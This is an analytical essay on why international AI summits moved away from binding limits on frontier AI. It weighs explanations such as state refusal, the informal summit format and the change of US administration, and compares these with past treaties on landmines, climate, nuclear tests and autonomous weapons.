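The British government gave its reasons several times. On the day, a spokesman for the prime minister said "This isn't about the US" and that the statement did not reflect British positions on opportunity and security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Two weeks later, in a written answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the science minister, Lord Vallance, repeated the complaints about governance and national security. But he also said that the government agreed with much of the text, and he called Britain an eager participant in all future summits.

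Ministers were vaguer about the wording. In April 2025 Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked Vallance which words the government had wanted removed, and he offered to write to her (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). In July another minister, Twycross (2025), answered a similar question from Lord Effingham in a letter that repeated the February explanation almost word for word. She added that Britain had signed separate summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity and still intended to bring forward AI legislation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, found it hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

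Taken at face value, these reasons are arguments for a stronger text, not signs of hostility to limits. The Law Gazette noted that Britain and the United States had declined to sign "apparently for contrary reasons", since the American vice president had attacked regulation at the summit.

There is reason to doubt the official account. Britain knew from hosting Bletchley that the summit texts covered only civil uses of AI, so it can't have expected them to address military AI. It could reasonably have wanted them to address weapons-related misuse by terrorists or criminals, which ministers had discussed at Seoul under the same limit.

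Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration is harder to reconcile with the official account. The declaration addressed national security no more fully than the Paris text, so ministers' stated objection should have led them to refuse again. British and American decisions matched at all four summits, so a wish to stay close to Washington explains the record better than the stated reasons do. This is only moderate evidence, since the government may have thought a second refusal, in India, would do too much damage.

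Neither explanation has much to do with limits. Peter Wildeford, who wants governments to set thresholds for dangerous AI and prepare responses, was glad the two countries did not sign. He objected to the statement's "platitudes" on diversity and inclusion, thought its attention to energy use was misplaced, and criticised it for omitting the risks of misuse and loss of control, which France had acknowledged at Bletchley. Mowshowitz also thought Britain was right not to sign, though he despaired of the summit as a whole. If people who favour strict safety measures would also have refused to sign, a government's refusal is poor evidence that it opposes such measures.

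### China's record

China endorsed the texts at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but not the ministers' statement at Seoul, which was the most specific of the four about danger and the only one with a plan for thresholds. A supporter of this reading could infer that China will endorse general warnings but not anything that might lead to limits.

Also at Seoul, the United States and a group of friendly countries issued the leaders' text without China, which may have made Beijing reluctant to endorse work that began in that group. McBride and Thierer mention another non-binding text that China refused, a blueprint on the military use of AI. They take that refusal as a sign that countries without liberal and democratic values are unlikely to join agreements on AI. Less than two weeks after they published, China signed the Paris statement, which refers to human rights and uses democratic-sounding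 language about inclusion, and the United States did not. Signing required nothing of China, but an explanation based on values gives little reason to expect it.

China's government set out its official position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, shortly before Bletchley. The initiative called for human control of AI, risk-based testing, and discussions within the United Nations about an international institution to govern the technology. It opposed exclusive groups and trade barriers that keep other countries from developing AI, a clear reference to American chip controls. It did not propose to cap or halt the training of frontier models.

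This position fits the signing record fairly well. By signing the Paris text (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), China backed an independent scientific panel on AI and the UN dialogue on governance. It had also supported the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which the Biden administration introduced. The Bletchley declaration fits less well, because China signed it even though Britain hosted the summit. Beijing appears willing to discuss AI's dangers and UN institutions, but resistant to rules that would lock in the American lead. Whether it would limit its own frontier developers is unknown.

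Krueger says that he concentrates on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating. That is a campaigner's judgement, and interest in regulating AI at home is different from accepting foreign inspectors. Even if he is right, a treaty would need both countries, so American refusal alone would be enough to prevent one. Evidence of Chinese openness therefore narrows the claim that states will not accept limits to a claim about the United States, but does not disprove it.

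### How frightened governments would have to be

The strongest objection to the refusal reading is that governments refuse limits only while they think the danger is small. A simple inequality helps to show what this means. A government that compares an agreement with a race should accept the agreement if

p × L > G + q × B

Here p is how much the government thinks the agreement would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and L is how bad the catastrophe would be. G is the gain the government gives up by keeping the agreement. The chance that its rival cheats is q, and B is the harm from falling behind if that happens.

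With made-up values of 1,000 for L, 20 for G, 100 for B and 30% for q, the right-hand side is 20 + 30 = 50, so the government should accept if the agreement cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than five percentage points. If good inspections lower the chance of cheating to 10%, the threshold falls to three points. Governments don't make decisions this way, but the inequality shows that with better verification, they can fear catastrophe less and still have reason to accept a treaty. On the weaker version of refusal, p was too low in 2025 and early 2026, while on the strong version no realistic value of p would be high enough.

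Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, studied the question in 2023 for an agreement he called CHARTS (Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards). Under CHARTS, governments and companies could not carry out training runs highly likely to produce powerful misaligned AI, meaning capable systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Regulators would identify those runs by signs such as size or the use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its behaviour. Verification would involve on-chip mechanisms, on-site inspections and dedicated institutions.

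Guest thought such an agreement would have to wait for what he called a risk awareness moment, after which concern about extreme AI risks in some group, such as policy elites or the public, is so high that extreme measures become "possible, though not inevitable". A disaster could cause such a moment, but so could a speech or a gradual change of opinion. He estimated about a 90% chance that CHARTS would require one among policy elites in the United States or China, and about a 60% chance that it would require one among the general public of at least one of the two countries.

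An agreement might need only one frightened government, because that government could offer the other side concessions in return for joining. Concessions would also help with the problem that an equal limit would set the leader back more. If China were the more worried, it could compensate the United States for giving up some of its lead. Guest doubted that third countries could bring about an agreement, since they have no good way to compel the two leading states.

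His estimates make the objection look weaker than people who cite perceived danger sometimes imply. He assumed that elites and the public in both countries had become alarmed, and that at least ten experienced people were working mainly on getting an agreement. He then gave a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would agree informally on what they wanted, and a 70% chance that serious negotiations with China would then follow. Together, these estimates imply only about a 40% chance of serious negotiations, even after a large rise in fear.

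Negotiations also take time. Guest found that five groups of past agreements, mostly on nuclear weapons and security, took an average of 4.5 years to negotiate. He lowered his estimate to about four years, with a plausible range of two to eight, because he expected frightened leaders to hurry. He did not estimate how long governments would have between becoming alarmed and losing the chance to act. Someone who gave a 50% chance that alarm comes at all, and a 50% chance that it leaves enough time, would put the chance of an agreement at 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. Guest based his figures on judgement because he found no good record of how often proposed agreements succeed, so they are useful mainly for showing how many conditions an agreement depends on.

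David Manheim, who followed the negotiations on the WHO's pandemic treaty, is more hopeful. He argues that governments needn't settle the technical details of an AI treaty before they start, because countries with a clear shared goal tend to work them out. Nuclear powers shared the goal of avoiding nuclear war, and a long series of treaties followed. Negotiators of the pandemic treaty never agreed on what it was for, and in his account they ended up with almost no real commitments. A reader who agreed with him added that it is too early to say China or the United States will never agree to a treaty. Nobody yet knows either government's red lines, and a government may accept terms it dislikes in exchange for concessions elsewhere, as happens in trade negotiations.

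That is a good reply to confident predictions of refusal, but not knowing the red lines is no reason to expect agreement either. The pandemic treaty also suggests that fear is not enough. Governments negotiated it after a disaster that killed millions, and they still insisted on full control of their own health policy. Manheim blames the lack of a common goal. Preventing unsafe superintelligence is a clear goal, but governments may not share it. McBride and Thierer point out that people disagree about what "safe" or "aligned" AI means even within one country, and since Seoul most governments have stopped naming loss of control in their joint texts.

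### When fear leads to racing

Fear might also make governments race harder. Aschenbrenner argued that the same capability makes AI both frightening and worth racing for. In the inequality, p rises, but so do G and B. If G and B in the earlier example both double while the chance of cheating stays at 30%, the agreement has to cut the risk by ten points instead of five, so a government could become twice as worried and be no closer to accepting limits.

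Kraus's history of 2023 describes the closest thing to a test of this. After OpenAI released ChatGPT and a more powerful model, a prominent open letter called for a pause in training anything stronger, and OpenAI's chief executive warned Congress of human extinction. Over the same period, Google's management declared a "code red", Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and Meta and Anthropic released significant models. Alarm helped produce the Bletchley Declaration but did not slow the race. This was a weak test, though, because most of the competitors were companies and few governments were anywhere near as concerned as Guest had in mind.

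January 2025 is a clearer case of fear leading to racing, though Americans then feared that a rival might be ahead. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Nvidia's shares suffered record losses, and an influential Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Governments would have a reason to slow down after an accident in which a developer lost control of its own model, but a devastating attack with a rival's model would give them a reason to build a better one. Many real incidents would have elements of both. Guest acknowledged that people who learn more about the risks of AI may also learn more about its benefits, and decide that the benefits justify a high level of risk.

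Alarm would also have to last for a treaty to be agreed. Wildeford argued after Paris that the mood there would pass, because the consensus about AI had been very different in each year since 2022. That is a reason not to treat Paris as a permanent refusal. It also makes it less likely that one frightening year will produce a treaty, since negotiations lasting about four years would have to continue through several such changes of mood.

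## The reading that only the summit format failed

There is good evidence that the AI summits, as governments run them, could not have produced binding limits. The view that only the summit format failed also implies that another forum could produce them, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### How the summits work

Governments usually create a standing organisation by treaty, and its staff then convene conferences, as with the UN climate conferences. The AI summits instead began with Britain calling a meeting. Other governments offered to hold the next ones, and nobody founded an organisation. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) examined this arrangement shortly before the Paris summit. Its thirty authors include Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's preparations for Bletchley, and researchers from Beijing and Shanghai. They thought the first two summits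 had been successful, but their description shows why no summit could have ended in a treaty.

The AI summits have no fixed procedure for choosing hosts, and each host decides whom to invite and what the summit is about. They have no permanent secretariat to keep records, arrange meetings and track whether governments have done what they promised. Velasco and colleagues call the series a forum for dialogue and consensus-building with no formal decision-making authority.

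The summits also lack a negotiating mandate, a decision by states that their delegates will work out an agreement on a stated subject, usually by a stated date. Without one, diplomats have no instructions to bargain over a treaty, and they couldn't finish one in two days anyway. If negotiations took 4.5 years, the average Guest found for past security agreements, they would run through several summits, most with a new host. The fate of the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds is unsurprising, since no office had the job of collecting proposals or reminding the French government that they were due, and the French government had other plans for its summit.

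Velasco and colleagues think informality also helped. Leaders could shape the event to suit themselves, which gave them a reason to attend and to press their guests for promises. Too many rules might have kept governments away. This is a fair defence of the early summits, but governments readily join something that requires little of them, and a treaty would require a great deal.

### What the hosts wanted

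The main subject of each summit has largely followed the host's national priorities, according to Velasco and colleagues. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, so a safety summit at Bletchley suited him. France wanted investors. Chatham House described India as using its summit to win business, show models trained on Indian data, and offer other countries an alternative to American and Chinese technology. India was also due to host a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies later in the year, and possibly the American and Chinese leaders as well, so it had little reason to propose a limit that would annoy both of them.

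The summits also grew very quickly:

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | About 100 | Over 1,000 | 600,000 recorded |
| **Countries** | 28, and the EU | More than 90 expected | 90 endorsed the text |
| **Admission** | By invitation | By invitation | Open to a wider public, with some closed sessions |
| **Programme** | Safety of frontier AI | Several tracks, including work, innovation and culture | Seven themes and a trade expo |

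The attendance figures, from *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), count a visitor to the New Delhi expo the same as a minister at Bletchley. Leaders and executives still met separately in India, so the part of the summit where governments might have negotiated grew much less than the total suggests.

Chatham House complained of overcrowding, but Alanoca and Okolo make nearly the opposite objection, that the main discussions left out civil society groups while technology executives set much of the tone.

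Crowding probably did less harm than Chatham House thinks. The warnings were already gone from the Paris text, though that summit was a small fraction of the size of New Delhi's, and bodies much larger than the Bletchley summit have agreed binding treaties. The host's choice of subject explains the change better.

### Proposals for a better summit

Velasco and colleagues would divide each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal only with the most capable AI systems. Its members might be the EU and fifteen countries, including the United States and China, with the leading AI companies taking part. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and cover whichever public benefits of AI the host chose. Track 1 members would choose hosts two years ahead by voting on bids, and would also meet between the annual summits. A small permanent team would work with the previous, current and next hosts.

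If governments had adopted this plan before Paris, France could not have sidelined frontier AI so easily. But hosts would still have had the final say over their summits' outcomes, and the new US administration would have had a seat on the committee that set the agenda for Track 1. The plan also lacks a negotiating mandate. Velasco and colleagues write that sustaining political will matters more than any particular design, which is close to conceding that the format was not the main obstacle.

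Chatham House proposes smaller meetings led by scientists, which it expects to be less political, and hopes that states such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland would champion the results. Some groups are already seeking agreement on "red lines", meaning risks that nobody should accept, such as AI helping with bioterrorism. Such work could supply definitions for a later treaty, but it would not make Washington or Beijing want one.

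Past cases can partly answer whether moving the talks can rescue a treaty. In each case below, it matters what else changed besides the venue and whether the states whose conduct caused the danger joined.

### Landmines

In the mid-1990s the main international rules on landmines came from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Campaigners wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, but the parties only tightened the rules at a review conference that ended in May 1996. They outlawed mines that ordinary detectors cannot find and required some others to self-destruct, but let states delay some of these changes for up to nine years.

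Governments that wanted a ban then left the forum. Canada invited them to Ottawa in October 1996, and at the close its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria wrote a draft. In June 1997, 97 governments meeting in Brussels endorsed the aim of a total ban. Only governments that endorsed it could take a full part in the final negotiations in Oslo that September, where the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote.

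The United States had wanted to negotiate on landmines in the Conference on Disarmament, which also worked by consensus. It joined the Oslo talks late and asked for an exception for Korea and a delay before the treaty took full effect, among other changes. The other delegations refused, the Americans withdrew their proposals, and the conference adopted the treaty without the changes. In December, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa, fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation.

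This is the best example of a new venue rescuing a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. The new forum took away their power to stop other countries without changing their minds.

The ban was still worth having, because mines kill people where armies lay them, and each country that gives them up removes some of the danger. A ban on dangerous frontier AI would remove little danger unless the countries developing it signed. Suppose the United States and China each have a project with a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. It stays at 19% if 160 countries without such projects sign a ban, falls to 10% if one of the two stops and the other continues at the same speed, and reaches zero only if both stop.

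The best reply is that outsiders control part of the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply other essential parts of the process. Together those countries could refuse to supply anyone who broke a limit, which would give an Ottawa-style treaty on AI far more force than the landmine ban had. It is hard to imagine them doing this to the United States, however, since several of them rely on it for their defence and have mostly tightened their export rules under American pressure.

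A treaty that the great powers haven't joined can also lose members near them. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving the landmine ban because they feared Russia, which had never joined it.

### Climate

Governments never moved the climate talks to another forum. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) compares those talks with the AI summits, starting in Berlin in 1995, when governments judged their existing promises inadequate before scientists had reached a strong consensus on the cause of warming. Two years later they agreed the Kyoto Protocol, which legally required industrialised countries, but not developing ones such as China, to cut emissions. American politicians objected that their economy would suffer while China's grew, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Perlo blames negotiators for misjudging what legislators at home would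 accept.

The talks at Copenhagen in December 2009 were meant to produce a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. On the last night, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the core of a short accord among themselves. A handful of countries objected to it in the full conference, which works by consensus and so could only "take note" of it. A small group of the states that mattered most had agreed where the full conference could not, but only by leaving out binding targets.

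In 2011 the same conference agreed to conclude a deal with legal force by 2015. Governments then let each country write its own target, and in November 2014 the United States and China announced theirs together. The Paris Agreement followed in December 2015. It legally obliges countries to submit a target every five years and report on progress, but not to meet the target. American negotiators insisted that the targets not be binding. Near the end of the talks they had a "shall" about emission cuts by rich countries changed to "should", which helped the president to join without seeking the Senate's approval.

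The UN climate talks failed in 2009 and succeeded in 2015 in the same forum, after governments changed what they were asking of each other. The Kyoto Protocol had set binding limits without the United States, and both leading emitters joined the Paris climate agreement only when the limits were voluntary. That agreement resembles the company pledges made at the Seoul AI summit, in which each company set its own threshold. A similar treaty on frontier AI might be achievable, but it would not set binding limits.

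Perlo still recommends that governments start outlining a treaty now, so that a text is ready if the risks become concrete.

### The nuclear test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in Geneva in October 1958. The talks stalled over underground explosions, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans and British wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but Soviet leaders thought inspections would be a cover for spying. The conference broke up in January 1962, and a committee of eighteen nations took over the negotiations. In August 1962 the Americans and British offered the committee a choice between a complete ban with inspections and a partial ban without them, but the Soviets rejected both.

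The Cuban missile crisis came two months later. Afterwards Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three inspections a year, while the Americans lowered their demand to about seven, and the talks stalled again. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the three powers would send senior envoys to Moscow. Before they arrived, Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The talks opened on 15 July, and the envoys initialled a treaty ten days later. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions from outside the other's territory.

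Unlike the landmine ban, this treaty did restrain the leading powers. It is the best precedent for the venue reading, but the move to Moscow is only one of several possible causes of the agreement. Three-power talks had already failed in Geneva, so limiting the talks to three powers was not enough. In 1963 Khrushchev accepted a partial ban close to one his diplomats had refused a year earlier. In between, he and Kennedy had nearly gone to war, and his relations with China had become much worse. The years in Geneva also helped, because the envoys could work from existing drafts, which lends some support to Perlo's advice.

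The leaders also gave up relatively little, since all three countries kept testing underground and building weapons. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years. Fallout from their tests did not undo the treaty's benefits, but a single rival frontier AI project might undo a pause.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a commission to bring atomic energy under international control. The United States was the only country with the bomb. In June its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines onwards. It would inspect every country, and no state could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for cheating. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

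Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. He wanted a treaty that first banned the bomb and destroyed existing stocks, with controls to follow, and he would not give up the veto. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its own programme while the Americans kept their bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm with no way of checking on the Soviet Union.

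The commission endorsed the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote made no difference because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Talks among fewer countries did no better. The foreign ministers of the three main allies had agreed on the commission in Moscow in December 1945, but they had not settled how control would work. Six powers consulted privately from August 1949, the month of the first Soviet test, until early 1950 without reaching agreement. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he may never have been open to a deal.

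Of these cases, the Baruch Plan most resembles a limit on frontier AI. One country was ahead, a rival was trying to catch up, both saw the technology as decisive for their security, and an agreement needed both. The superpowers did eventually limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, 26 years after the plan. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, and satellites let each side count the other's launchers without inspectors. Most people who worry about superintelligence think governments have far less than 26 years.

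### Autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, parties to the CCW have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The rules under discussion would restrict how armies use such weapons, not how anyone trains a frontier model. The talks are still a useful test of whether only the summit format failed, because this forum has nearly everything the summits lack. A treaty established it, experts meet regularly on one subject, and its parties can adopt binding protocols. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that they have done so on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

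Before the review conference of November 2026, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, though not on whether it should be binding. Campaigners wanted the conference to open negotiations at once and finish within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, by the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The most detailed account of what happened next is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for such rules. In his telling, the text changed as follows:

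1. On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda and threw the conference into disarray.
2. Earlier in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
3. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal stood in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. One suggested replacement for "negotiate" was "consider and formulate".
4. On Friday, delegates considered a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law.
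5. Overnight, supporters of a treaty reduced this to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", to bring in Russia and the United States.
6. At about two in the morning, the text still had states "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions.
7. By half past three, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

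The parties gave themselves two years for this. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the experts can recommend a binding instrument, which Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said was "still open". But the parties would have to adopt it by consensus.

The consensus rule is one possible explanation for the lack of a binding mandate. All 128 parties have to agree, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Under the two-thirds rule used in Oslo, 86 votes would have been enough. If the 98 supporters were all parties to the convention and voted in line with their statements, the mandate would have passed easily.

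The consensus rule has not always prevented binding law. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, states that the convention has produced no new law in thirty years, but that overlooks a 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions. In 1995 the parties banned blinding lasers by consensus, before armies had made much use of them. The United States, Russia and China all later joined that protocol, and none of them had much to lose by doing so. Consensus fails when a military power wants to keep the weapon, and this time several did. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and Israel held up the talks mainly because they opposed a binding instrument.

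The rule does make it harder to learn what the other states wanted. According to Antena 3, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia obstructed deliberately, while the Americans, though also reluctant about a binding treaty, looked for wording everyone could accept. Antena 3 lists China among the countries that supported or were open to a new protocol. It lists Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, yet it also says European and NATO states were supportive. Once Russia refused, none of these governments had to show whether it would have accepted binding rules.

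Without the consensus rule, treaty negotiations would probably be under way by now, but Russia would probably stay out and the United States might too. Løvold thinks that states that want rules will have to negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. There are enough of them to do so, since 163 states backed a call to negotiate in a UN General Assembly committee in October 2026, according to the Red Cross statement that Anews quoted. The likely result would be a treaty like the one on landmines, which could do some good for civilians but would leave the main developers of these weapons free to carry on.

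All this slightly favours the view that the leading states would refuse limits anywhere over the view that only the summit format failed. A weak result in Geneva was perhaps 90% likely on the first view. It was perhaps 70% likely on the second, since a single forum might still fail because of Russia even if another could produce limits on frontier AI. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, which would raise a 50% credence in refusal to 56%. A government might also accept limits on frontier AI while rejecting them on weapons, because autonomous weapons mostly threaten its enemies, while a frontier model that escapes control could threaten the government itself.

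The summits have no consensus rule, so 57 countries could sign at Paris without the United States. This does little to help limit frontier AI, because a limit needs both the United States and China, which would give each a veto under any voting rules. Talks between the two would remove Russia's veto and the host's power over the agenda, but a deal would still depend on both governments wanting one.

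## The reading that one US administration caused the retreat

The change of government in Washington is an obvious possible cause of the retreat. Under Joe Biden, the United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and joined the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Three weeks later his government refused to sign the Paris statement, and his vice president told the summit that he had not come to talk about safety.

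Between the Seoul and Paris summits, France also took over as host, and Rishi Sunak, who had started the summits, lost the British election in July 2024. Timing alone therefore can't show that the Trump administration was responsible for the retreat. It helps to know what its officials rejected and what other governments were already doing beforehand.

### What Vance and Kratsios ruled out

In Paris on 11 February 2025, JD Vance said that he was there to discuss AI opportunity and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety" (*Remarks*, 2025, transcript published by Roll Call). He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. He also argued that the companies asking most loudly for safety rules are often those that already dominate the market, so governments should ask who benefits.

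His examples of bad regulation were European laws on online content and data protection. He did not discuss catastrophic harm or loss of control, so he gave no reason for rejecting limits meant to prevent them. He called for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it, and said that safety concerns would not all "go out the window". He also promised to work with allies to keep dangerous AI capabilities from adversaries. A government can support strict controls of that kind and still refuse any cap on its own developers.

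Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was blunter in New Delhi a year later. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, adding that the administration had said this many times (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He complained that the UN's dialogue on AI governance maintained an atmosphere of fear. He also warned that governments could abandon AI as, in his view, they had abandoned nuclear power for decades.

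Kratsios objected to "bureaucracies and centralized control" and to international efforts that are symbolic or take away countries' self-determination. The United States and China could agree to restrict their own companies without creating a world regulator, so his objections do not rule out such a deal, but he gave no sign of wanting one. The bilateral diplomacy he recommended focused mostly on exporting American AI. He also announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and supported a national policy framework from Congress.

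In 2026 a Trump official welcomed the summits' move from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but doubted that the change was much more than "cosmetic". So he thought international discussion of AI was still too concerned with risk. That is a little surprising if his government had been steering the summits, though he may have had the UN mainly in mind.

### France's plans before the inauguration

The summit got its new name while Biden was still president. French officials then organised their preparations around five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance. A University of Arizona summary, *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), reports that Vance endorsed President Macron's emphasis on opportunity, so the Americans were agreeing with their host on this point.

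Trump won the election in November 2024, so French officials had almost three months to guess what his government would tolerate. They might have left severe risk out of the January draft before any American asked. That could explain some of the draft's wording, but not the priorities that France chose earlier.

The better argument is that nobody pressed France to keep the Seoul plan. American officials had supported the plan, and in November 2024 they hosted the first meeting of an international network of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco. If Kamala Harris had won, her officials would probably have asked France what had happened to the thresholds. France might have added a paragraph, or let the institutes continue the work in a side meeting. The summit would still have been mainly about investment, but governments might not have dropped the plan altogether.

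### What the Biden administration had asked for

There is no public sign that the Biden administration proposed binding international limits on frontier AI. It obtained voluntary safety promises from leading companies in July 2023. Its executive order in October required developers to report their largest training runs to the government but did not cap them. Abroad, Biden's officials promoted a declaration on military AI and a UN resolution, neither binding.

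The Biden administration did sign one binding treaty on AI. In September 2024 the United States was among the first signatories of a convention drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries. Parties have to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not restrict how capable a model can be or how developers train it, and each party can choose how to deal with private companies, as American negotiators had wanted. So the administration was willing to accept international law on AI, but this treaty required little of the companies building the most capable models.

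Harris's interests also went beyond catastrophic risk. In a London speech on the first day of the Bletchley summit, she asked governments to address existing harms as well, such as people losing their health care because of a faulty algorithm. A Harris administration would probably have liked the Paris statement's language on inclusion, and might have signed it without changes.

The election could matter a great deal to the retreat and very little to the chance of a treaty, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose the thresholds plan had a 60% chance of surviving the Paris summit under Harris and a 10% chance under Trump. Suppose also that governments had a 30% chance of agreeing on thresholds if the plan survived, and that agreed thresholds had a 20% chance of becoming legal limits. The chance of limits by this route is then 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 3.6%, under Harris and 0.6% under Trump.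 Trump's victory makes the plan one-sixth as likely to survive but lowers the chance of limits by only three percentage points. Even if the later steps were impossible under Trump, the loss would be 3.6 points.

So anyone who thinks the election ruined a good chance of a treaty must think the later steps were much more likely than this. Biden's record gives little reason to think so, though his past caution is an imperfect guide to what he or his successor would have done after the alarming events of 2026.

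### Whether other governments needed pushing

France and India each had their own reasons to move the summits' focus away from severe risk. The 57 countries that signed in Paris also accepted a text that the United States refused. France kept the environment and the UN in that text, reportedly against Washington's wishes. It could have kept a sentence on severe risk too without losing anything more, unless it still hoped until the last moment that the Americans would sign. The omission therefore looks more like a French choice than an American one.

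European governments did not simply copy Washington. The Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) described a growing divide between the United States and its European allies on AI governance, at a time when the EU was enforcing its AI Act. These governments were willing to disagree with the Trump administration about regulation at home, but they did not use the summit to disagree with it about catastrophic risk.

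American influence is a better explanation of the New Delhi text. By February 2026 it was clear that the Trump administration would refuse a declaration it disliked, and India wanted both Washington and Beijing to endorse its text. Making nearly everything voluntary and leaving out risk was a good way to get both endorsements. India would probably have focused on access and adoption whoever was US president, but a different president might have asked for some safety language in return for an endorsement.

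### How the administration's position changed in 2026

If the Trump administration caused the retreat because it was opposed to AI limits on principle, it should have kept opposing them. Its record is less consistent:

| Date | What the administration did | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| **February 2025** | Refused to sign the Paris statement | None |
| **February 2026** | Endorsed the New Delhi declaration | None |
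| **Early June 2026** | Set up government review of the most advanced models before release | Voluntary for companies |
| **12 June 2026** | Ordered Anthropic to keep two models from all foreign nationals | Binding on the company |
| **Late June 2026** | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers | A request, which OpenAI accepted |
| **29 September 2026** | Signed an accord with six companies on safety controls | Voluntary |

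The first two decisions are easy to reconcile, because the New Delhi declaration contained little that the administration could object to. The endorsement does not seem to have mattered much to American officials, since the White House's official summary of the trip, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), leaves it out and concentrates on exports.

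The events of June are harder to reconcile with the speeches. On 12 June the US government used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own employees, from access to the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Strictly speaking, Anthropic took the models off the market to comply with a ban on foreign access, rather than the government withdrawing them for assessment.

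Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. Gold (2026) reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". On the day of that release, the administration let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Officials were also close to allowing Fable 5 back, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

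The order to Anthropic fits Vance's Paris speech quite well, because he had promised to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, treats the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. The request to OpenAI was a bigger departure, since it also restricted American customers.

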